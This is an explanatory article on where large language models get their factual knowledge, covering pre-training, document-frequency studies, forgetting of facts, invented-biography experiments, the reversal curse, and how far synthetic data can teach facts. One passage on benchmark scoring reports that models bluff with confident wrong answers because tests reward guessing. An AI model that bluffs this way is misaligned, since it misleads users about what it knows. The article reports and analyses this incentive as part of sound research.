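# Where large language models get their factual knowledge: pre-training, and how far synthetic data can replace it

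## Pre-training, factual knowledge and synthetic data: the basic ideas

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A good model can often name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) without a document or search engine, so the answer must come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The usual account is that most of it enters the weights during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Other language models now generate a growing share of pre-training text, and whether a model can learn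 the same facts from such text depends on how models learn facts.

### What next-token prediction teaches

At every position in a training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and nudges the weights so as to raise it. The quantity that it lowers is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token xₜ given the text before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more as that probability falls, with a very large loss when the probability is close to 0.

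Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born in 1896." A model can predict from grammar that a place or a year follows "born in", but not which year. A model that can place Racim only within a century might spread its probability evenly over a hundred years, for a loss of log 100, or about 4.6, on that token. A model whose weights link Racim to 1896, and which gives that year a probability of 0.9, has a loss of about 0.1. The earlier words don't reveal the year, so a model can cut its loss from 4.6 to 0.1 only by storing the link. Nobody has to label the sentence as a fact or ask a question about it.

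From here on, "fact" means something a learner has to be told, such as a person's birth year. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts "arbitrary" and contrast them with systematic ones, such as arithmetic. Arithmetic is a skill, because a model that has learned the procedure can work out (7 − 4) × 7 even if that calculation appears nowhere in its corpus. No procedure yields a person's birthday. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones for each person, and no pattern separates them.

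In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pre-training documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. A document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with the others, whereas the influential documents for factual questions differed from one question to the next. The percentages are rough, because the influence scores are approximations and the documents were only a sample of the corpus, but the contrast is wide. A corpus has to include the particular birthdays a model is meant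 to learn, but it can teach the model to calculate slopes while leaving out nearly every particular slope.

### The stages of training

Developers rarely publish their full training recipe, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, does so for six open models. The team pre-trained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens, and writes that this stage gives a model "most of its knowledge and its general language ability". Mid-training kept the same next-token objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents and more reasoning and code. Post-training, which shapes behaviour, then combined supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a checker scores the outcome, and the weights are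 adjusted towards what scored well. A base model is one that has not yet gone through post-training.

Two other open models have comparable figures, which *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects.

| Model | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Pre-training share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) | 87% |
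| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 97% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 71% |

The borders between stages have blurred, since recipes like K2-Horizon's already mix instruction-style data into pre-training. A stage's share of the tokens also doesn't measure its share of the facts, because a few hundred billion tokens could hold a great many facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, turned the facts of some 6.7 million Wikipedia articles into 19.3 billion tokens of training text, about a seventeenth of the tokens in K2-Horizon's fine-tuning. Developers mostly use fine-tuning to shape behaviour, so the table is a reason to expect most facts to come from pre-training, but it is no evidence that they could not come from elsewhere.

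### Storing a fact, recalling it, looking it up

A model may answer a factual question wrongly because the fact is missing from its weights or because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these causes apart without access to weights or training data. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, which they call encoding, they gave a model the original passage cut off just before the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked two wordings of the direct question (at which club did Oasis play their first gig?) and two of the reverse (who played their first gig there?). The model had eight tries at each question. A fact counted as stored if more than half the gradable answers were right on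 at least one of the two storage tasks, and as recalled only if the model passed all four recall questions.

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12%. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one success in two but as recalled only after four in four. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so models may well store more obscure material less reliably. But the definitions cannot explain why GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direct order and 74% in the reverse. When shown the right answer among wrong ones, most of the 13 models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Any method of teaching facts can therefore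 fail in two ways, by not storing them or by storing them in a form that the model can recall only from the original wording.

Retrieval avoids both problems. A search system finds a relevant passage and places it in the prompt, and the model answers from that passage. In the experiments of *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a model of only 2.7 billion parameters that received one Wikipedia paragraph per question beat the far larger GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects. Retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate on well-known subjects, because the retrieved passage misled them. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect scores on a newer test of obscure questions when models can use tools. Calderon and colleagues argue that models still need parametric knowledge for speed and fluency, and for combining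 facts across contexts.

### How closed-book tests score an answer

A closed-book test asks a model questions without giving it documents or tools. The oldest one in common use, *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), was originally a reading test. It paired some 96,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, such as "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?", with documents in which systems had to find the answers. Without the documents it tests memory, though it leaves current models little room to improve. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a database of facts, by filling templates for 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Each question carries the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject, so a score can be broken down by how well known the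 subject is. An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer word for word. This rule is easy to apply, but it also rewards lucky guesses on relations with few plausible answers, such as colours.

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,326 questions with one undisputed answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong and two people had independently arrived at the same answer. Haas and colleagues cleaned up SimpleQA to make the 1,000-question SimpleQA Verified. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when a Colombian municipality was founded), corrected wrong answers, and set an acceptable range for numbers.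 They also favoured questions that leading models had missed, so the cleaned set is no easier than the original.

Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The headline F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share it got right among those it attempted. With c correct answers out of n attempts on N questions, F = 2c / (N + n). One more attempt, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 0.30 therefore gains on average from any guess with a better than 15% chance of being right. Plain accuracy is even more lenient towards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that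 this is one reason why models bluff, and they propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence.

Two rows in the results of Haas and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and got 53.8% of those right. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and got 54.1% of those right. Their F-scores were 52.3 and 28.3, but we cannot tell from these scores whether Claude Opus 4 knew half as much or just answered less often. In the method notes to *SimpleQA Verified*, its own run of the test, the research group Epoch AI lists refusal rates from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Since August 2026 Epoch AI has added an instruction to every question that tells the model to guess, and it now reports plain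 accuracy. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%.

A low score could also mean that the tested facts were missing from the model's training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes this less likely in its closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, by requiring that Wikipedia support every answer.

### The claim, and two ways to read it

The claim that most of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters comes from pre-training emerged in 2023 from work on fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also teach a model some facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes (the code for ataxia is HP:0001251). The model gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms before fine-tuning and 71.9% after 20 passes through the data.

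The 800 codes don't undermine the weaker claim, because they are very few compared with the facts the model already held. The claim would be in doubt if fine-tuning could add facts on the scale of pre-training, make them as easy to recall, and leave existing knowledge undamaged. It would also be in doubt if a base model's weights lacked a large part of what its post-trained version can state. A higher closed-book score after post-training would not be enough to show that the base model lacked those facts, because post-training can also improve recall or make the model more likely to attempt an answer.

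If the claim is true, there are two possible explanations. The stage reading is that something about pre-training itself makes the weights receptive to new facts. One candidate is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In *K2-Horizon*, it stays at its peak throughout pre-training for every model but the smallest, then drops to a tenth of that during mid-training. The exposure reading is that a model learns a fact by training on it many times in varied wordings, whatever the stage. A web-sized corpus provides this repetition, while a fine-tuning set often states each fact only once.

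The two readings make different predictions about synthetic data and late training. If exposure matters, a developer could write varied statements of a fact deliberately and add them at any point. If the stage matters, the same statements should be learned less well late than early. A clean test would use the same text at different stages. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not run that test, but they trained on five phrasings of each fact over 20 passes, and the model learned most of the facts. That is a hundred exposures per fact, far more than fine-tuning usually gives, so the result favours the exposure reading. Their other main result slightly favours the stage reading. Where the untuned model had produced the right code at least once in 50 random attempts, it learned the code after 2.9 passes on average, against 11.4 for the rest, so what it had already picked up in pre-training made later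 teaching much quicker.

### Grounded and ungrounded synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model, called the generator. It is used in large amounts, with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon's pre-training data. How well it teaches facts depends on whether the generator was given a source to work from.

Grounded synthetic data comes from a generator with a source document in its prompt. For example, given a passage saying that the American fitness teacher Callan Pinckney's exercise videos sold over 6 million copies, the generator can write the question "How many copies did Callan Pinckney's videos sell?" and the right answer, even if it had no prior knowledge of her. Wang and colleagues first extract single facts from the document and then have the generator write around each one, because otherwise it tends to skip table rows, minor names and exact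 dates. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the generator rephrases web documents and removes scraping artifacts.

Ungrounded synthetic data comes from a prompt with no source, such as "Write an encyclopedia entry on Callan Pinckney." *BeyondWeb* (2025) calls this approach "generator-driven" because it uses an existing model as a "knowledge bank". The entry will include the correct sales figure if the generator has it in its weights and reproduces it; otherwise, the entry will probably give a different figure in equally confident prose.

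A generator can pass on only facts that it already stores or finds in its prompt, along with what follows from them. For example, a model that has the birth dates of the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, can write that he was 30 years older, even if no document it saw did the subtraction. Anything else it writes about the world is invented, though occasionally correct by luck. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also show that even if the corpus has no errors, a well-calibrated base model must get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the corpus. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A generator may also store facts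 that it cannot recall from a bare prompt, so text generated without source material is likely to contain fewer facts than the generator's weights.

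## Counting documents: how a fact's frequency in the training text affects whether a model knows it

If models learn facts through next-token prediction, they should be best at the facts that their training corpus states most often. Testing this requires a corpus that outsiders can search, and only a few existed in 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched five of them, including the training corpora of two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

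### Matching questions to documents

A document that could teach a model the answer to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" will almost certainly mention both Dante and Florence. The team therefore ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question in TriviaQA and in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, they counted the documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer.

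The count overstates how many documents state the fact. When the team read matched documents for 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were irrelevant. A count of 1,000 may therefore include only about 330 documents that state the fact.

Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the count. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten matching documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. These figures are now outdated. The largest models of the time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, not trillions, and the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in their test. The BLOOM study also forecast that the model would need a quintillion parameters (a quadrillion, in the paper's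 introduction) to match people on questions with fewer than 100 documents. That forecast is outdated too, because it extrapolated from model size alone.

The correlation could have other causes: questions about obscure things may be harder, or the subject's fame may matter regardless of what the documents say about it. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which shows that those questions are clear, though not that the facts are equally easy to remember. Among questions with fewer than five matching documents, model accuracy was unrelated to how many documents mentioned the subject alone or the answer alone, which suggests that fame is not the explanation.

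To test whether document counts affect accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4. They then drew 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every matching document, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained the model again from scratch. On questions that originally had few matching documents, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference. On questions that originally had many, the retrained model did much worse. The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. That decline would show mainly on the questions with many documents, because accuracy on the others was already low. It is unlikely to account for the whole drop, but the test would have been better controlled if other text had replaced the deleted documents.

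### When the answer is missing from the corpus

Kandpal and colleagues threw out every question with a count of zero, assuming the linker had made a mistake. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) kept such questions and compared them with the rest. They used nanochat, a family of small models pre-trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of 97 million educational web pages. For each of about 14,000 questions, they retrieved the 100 best-matching pages, kept those that contained the answer word for word, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding passage answered the question. About 66% of the Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, passed. Gu and colleagues call these questions "supported".

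A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 11.4% of the supported SQuAD questions from memory and 1.5% of the unsupported ones. Part of this gap may exist because the unsupported questions are somewhat harder. With the original Wikipedia passage in its prompt, the model still did better on the supported questions, answering 67% of them and 55% of the unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that stored knowledge helps a model use a passage, but a difference in difficulty would also explain it. Either way, a gap of about a fifth with the passage is too small to explain the more than sevenfold gap without it.

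Within the supported group, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on those with 1 to 5. The exception was the smallest model, with 561 million parameters, which answered under 1% of the questions correctly by exact match and showed no such increase. So the corpus determines which facts a model can learn, and the model's size limits how many of them it learns.

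### Frequency as a guess

A model can also be right about famous things without knowing the fact in question. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked the open OLMo-2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and counted how often each name occurs in the OLMo-2 corpus. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Early in training, the models tended to pick the name that occurs more often, which in this pair is France. Later they favoured a position in the question, first or last, and the larger models began to choose based on the true answer only after that. On country area, the 32-billion-parameter model reached this last stage after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion one after about a trillion, while the two smaller models never did.

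Picking the more familiar name is often a good guess when the question asks which of two things is larger, because large countries, for example, get more mentions. But models also did this when asked which was smaller, even though it usually gives the wrong answer. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, familiarity was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

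Chan and colleagues also trained 163-million-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text that mentioned every country about equally often. The models trained on the balanced text showed the habit less and learned to compare countries sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its topics, and the team makes no causal claim about large models. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a closed-book score on famous subjects as a simple count of stored facts.

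### How exposures add up and fade

Counting documents doesn't explain why ten documents are too few for a model to learn a fact and ten thousand are enough. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked the learning process step by step. They took partly trained versions of the open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and resumed pre-training on the original data in the original order. They added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars under its prime minister Zorgon, so that the facts would be new to the models. They inserted 40 passages once each, 40 others ten times in identical form, and 40 more in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between insertions. They then continued ordinary pre-training for another 1,500 steps.

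At each step the team measured the log-probability the model assigned to a short phrase completing a sentence about the passage. Some test sentences were copied word for word from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine facts from different sentences, for example that a pact with Ganymede resulted from diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure and then sank as training went on with other text. The jump was largest for the original sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combinations, although the gains on combinations also faded most slowly in nearly every condition. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than reworded ones but faster forgetting, so by the end the two had left similar gains. (Varied wording matters more for whether a model can use a fact, which is the subject of the next section.)

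The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. But models that had already seen about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same from a new passage, even when all three used the same learning rate. Chang and colleagues conclude that more data helps because the model meets more facts often enough, not because it gets better at learning them.

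Forgetting followed a simple rule. If t is the number of steps since the last exposure, the share of the gain that remains is roughly

share left = 1 − a · log₁₀ t

where a was 0.23 for paraphrased test sentences in the 7-billion model that had already seen 500 billion tokens, when the insertions varied in wording. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps thus costs another 23 percentage points of the original gain. The line reaches zero after about 22,000 steps, or some 90 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold": if a fact comes round less often than that, each gain is gone before the next arrives, however long pre-training lasts.

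### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a painter's correct birth year a probability of 1%, as it would if it could place the birth only within a century. Pre-training runs for 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, or 2 trillion tokens. One painter's birth year appears in 5 documents and another's in 5,000, spread evenly through the run. Suppose also that each exposure adds an illustrative 0.2 to the log-probability of the correct year, and that each gain fades separately by the rule above.

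| | 5 exposures | 5,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between exposures | 100,000 | 100 |
| Share of a gain left when the next exposure comes | none | 54% |
| Past exposures that still count at that point | 0 | 222 |
| Total gain in log-probability at that point | 0 | 4.4 |
| Probability of the right year | 1% | about 80% |

The probability of the obscure painter's year rises to 1.2% after each exposure and falls back to 1% long before the next, while the famous painter's gains overlap. The remaining effects of the last 222 exposures add up to about 22 full gains, and 22 × 0.2 = 4.4, which multiplies the probability by about 80. The model reaches this level within the first 5% of the run, and the other 4,778 exposures only keep it there. With 500 exposures instead of 5,000, the same sum gives about 1.5%, so a tenfold difference in frequency can determine whether the model can state a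 fact.

The example assumes that gains add up evenly, which good evidence supports. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the 50-billion-token mid-training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with thousands of extra documents inserted. Compared with similar papers left out of the training text, one copy of a scientific paper raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.023, and 32 copies raised it by 0.726, nearly 32 times as much.

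It is less certain that a gain vanishes at a fixed point. Chang and colleagues followed their models for only 1,500 steps after the last insertion, so the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. In the OLMo 2 rerun, 19% of the effect of a single exposure remained after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, while the rule above predicts about 5%. A falling learning rate probably slowed the forgetting in that run, but the effect may well level off instead of disappearing.

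### How often is often enough

On this account, a model's memory of a fact depends on how far apart the exposures are, and therefore on the count relative to the length of training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found further support for this in *Hubble*, where they inserted texts up to 256 times into the pre-training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The same number of copies left a weaker memory after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training were forgotten by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were remembered better than texts spread over the whole run.

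This is why no single number of documents makes a fact learnable. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed invented biographies into a billion tokens of web text and trained small models on it. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. Those numbers are low compared with the 5,000 in the example, but the run lasted only about 30,000 steps, so a fact with 100 exposures appeared about once every 300 steps.

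How much repetition helps can also depend on its language. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts, up to 1,000 times per language, into the pre-training data of models trained on two languages at once. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. But for a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language counted for only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. At that rate, a thousand Arabic exposures to a fact would help this model answer in English about as much as nine English ones.

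### What the counts leave open

These experiments show that exposure matters, but they don't show that it has to happen in pre-training. Some of the results are evidence against pre-training having a special role. Chang and colleagues found no sign that a model learns a new fact more readily early in pre-training than much later, and the documents inserted in the OLMo 2 rerun had an effect even though they were added only in mid-training. After the full post-training recipe, 89% of the effect of a single exposure remained.

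The learning rate complicates this. In the rerun it fell steadily to zero, and the peak effect of one exposure fell with it, from 0.084 for documents inserted early to 0.022 for those inserted late. Later training then erased more of the effect of the early documents, so both groups ended up about level. A model may therefore learn less from each exposure in a late stage with a low learning rate, but also forget less of it.

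Most of these measurements also concern the probability of a text, which doesn't always match a model's ability to answer questions about it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught an already trained model facts one after another by repeating statements of them. Facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any test question still kept about 69% of their gain in log-probability, and many of the wrong answers named the newest fact instead. A model can therefore stop giving a fact in its answers while its weights still hold much of what it learned.

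A fact's document count predicts whether a model will know it. But none of these studies taught a model the same facts both during and after pre-training, so they don't show whether the same documents would have worked as well later.

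## Invented biographies: when a memorised fact can be used

Chang and colleagues found that ten identical copies of a passage and ten reworded ones produced similar gains in log-probability, but wording matters a great deal for answering questions. The cleanest evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers about models trained on text that the two researchers made up. A model trained on web text may know where Abraham Lincoln was born because it saw a biography or because it saw the same question on a quiz page. Because Allen-Zhu and Li invented the people in their text, they know every sentence the model has seen.

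### A hundred thousand people

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the first five at random, so a model can get them right only by storing them. The work city is where the employer has its headquarters. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, New Jersey, studied Communications at MIT and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her biography has six sentences, one per attribute, such as "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms." A program picked each sentence from about 50 templates.

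The two researchers pre-trained a small, 124-million-parameter model on only the biographies until it predicted the attributes in the text almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and asked it the same six questions about the other half, counting only exact answers. If Anya is in the second half, the model has read her biography hundreds of times but has never seen a question about her.

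### One wording or five

With one biography per person, the model got only 9.7% of the answers right, and two of the six attributes raised that average. It got a third of the birth dates right, probably because the date always came straight after the name. Work cities are easy to guess, since answering "New York" every time is right for 13.7% of people. The model did much worse on the other four attributes. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies, although fine-tuning had taught it the answers for the first half of the people. Such a model can recite Anya's biography word for word but fail to answer a question about where she works.

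Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the pre-training text.

| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Correct answers about people like Anya |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once for each person | 4.4% |
| One wording in five different sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same sentence order | 41% |
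| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

Every row had the same amount of training, about 540 exposures to Anya's biography, counted as in the previous section. The model read either one text 540 times or five texts 108 times each, so only the variety differed. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, and adding a French translation raised accuracy to about 40%.

### Where the model attaches a fact

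Next-token prediction explains the failure. When the model has to predict "Meta Platforms" in Anya's only biography, it has already read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. It can predict her employer from any combination of these that identifies her, and the loss is equally low whichever one it uses. It may learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta, without linking Meta to her name. A question that gives only her name then leaves out the details the model relies on. If the biography is repeated with its sentences in a different order each time, the employer sometimes comes right after the name, so the name is the only cue that is always available.

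To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pre-trained model and ran biographies through it. At the position just before each attribute, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts all six attributes from the model's internal state there. When the model had been pre-trained on one fixed biography per person, the probes identified the employer about 2% of the time until the last word before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five shuffled wordings per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

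A second probe read the model's state after an input of only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked the accuracy on questions. A smaller change to the text, repeating the full name in every sentence ("Anya Briar Forger" instead of "she"), had much the same effect on the first probe. With five wordings in a fixed order, the first probe could identify the employer at the start of the biography for 5.5% of people. Repeating the name raised this to 98.1%.

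### Questions in pre-training, and help from celebrities

Besides varying the text, another remedy is to put the questions into pre-training, which Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training. They pre-trained a model on everyone's biography together with questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. When the Llama model had written the biographies in a more natural style, the figure was 77.7%.

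The model first learned the answers about the first half of the people from the questions, and then learned those people's biographies. It learned the other people's biographies, and how to answer questions about them, only later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers to pass the test. Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, far more than in any ordinary corpus, and accuracy was lower with a smaller share.

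Mixing biographies with questions also works in models already pre-trained on web text. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 invented people. They trained some copies on all the biographies and then on questions about half the people, and others on the same material shuffled together. The shuffled copies scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the remaining people, although both groups had stored the biographies equally well. In the shuffled copies, a question about a person usually produced an internal state close to the one the biography had produced, which let the model retrieve the stored answer.

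Allen-Zhu and Li's first result seems to support the stage reading, the idea that pre-training itself makes a model receptive to facts, because questions that came after pre-training did not make badly stored facts usable. But Zhang and colleagues made both changes after pre-training, and the order of the text still determined the outcome.

Text about other people can also help the model answer questions about Anya. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, left the original people with one shuffled biography each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with the Llama-written text. The probes showed that the model attached the original people's attributes more directly to their names. It had apparently learned a way of storing biographies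 from the celebrity text and used it for everyone.

The benefit depends on the texts being similar. Celebrity biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the others, and replacing them with a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles did not solve the problem. *Decoupled Knowledge Learning for Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (*DKL*, 2026) reports a similar effect with a real book, where training on questions about chapters 1 to 3 also improved answers about chapters 4 and 5.

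### Recalling a fact is not enough to use it

In part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li took the model trained on five shuffled wordings, which could give almost anyone's birth date, and asked it questions whose answers follow from the date. It could answer "October 2, 1996" when asked for Anya's birth date and still fail when asked only for her birth year, because the year always came after the month and day in the training text.

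They also asked whether Anya was born in an even month. This takes one step, from October to "yes". After fine-tuning on such questions about 10,000 people, the model was right 75.9% of the time for people outside that group, where guessing gives 50%. When it wrote "October" before answering, it was right 94.2% of the time.

Comparisons were harder still. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary rank and asked which of two people had the major that ranked higher. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model got 53.9% right when it answered directly, against 99.6% when it first wrote down both majors. Practice at writing the majors down barely improved its direct answers. A much larger model, fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples, also did little better than chance.

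Current chatbots usually write out some reasoning before they answer, which removes much of this difficulty. Tests by Calderon and colleagues showed that reasoning also helps with questions that need no intermediate step. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this to two effects. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and stating related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

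### From the attribute back to the name

Allen-Zhu and Li then reversed the question, asking for the first name of the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes, pre-training included five shuffled wordings of each biography, and questions were mixed into the training data from the start. It improved only when the training biographies stated some attributes before the name. Other researchers found the same failure at about the same time and named it the reversal curse. In 2023, GPT-4 was able to supply the next sentence when given one from *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time.

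The cause is again what the model has to predict. A biography that opens with "Anya Briar Forger" never trains the model to produce her name from her birthday. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, after training on facts in one direction only, the right answer to the reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones. The problem is not a failure to understand that relations have inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this separately and found that training text in both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

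A different training objective can also help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in sentences about fictional celebrities and trained models to fill them in. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to 86% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45% for Google's Gemma 3, which reads left to right. When the hidden words never included the person's name, accuracy was zero. Even the successful models seemed to store the name-to-birthday and birthday-to-name links as separate facts, rather than infer one from the other.

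Frontier models do far better than the small ones on reverse questions, as GPT-5's scores showed. The web probably states many facts in both orders. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

### The plateau, and what happens to newcomers

These experiments measured a model at the end of training. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a 44-million-parameter model learned facts about 64,000 invented people during training. Each biography was a fresh mix of shuffled sentences, and the team tested the model on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person.

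The model learned in three stages. It first learned which values are possible, for example that a major is one of about a hundred subjects. Its loss then stopped falling for a while, at the level achievable using the possible values but no information about any particular person. The model began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. Doubling the number of people almost doubled the length of the plateau.

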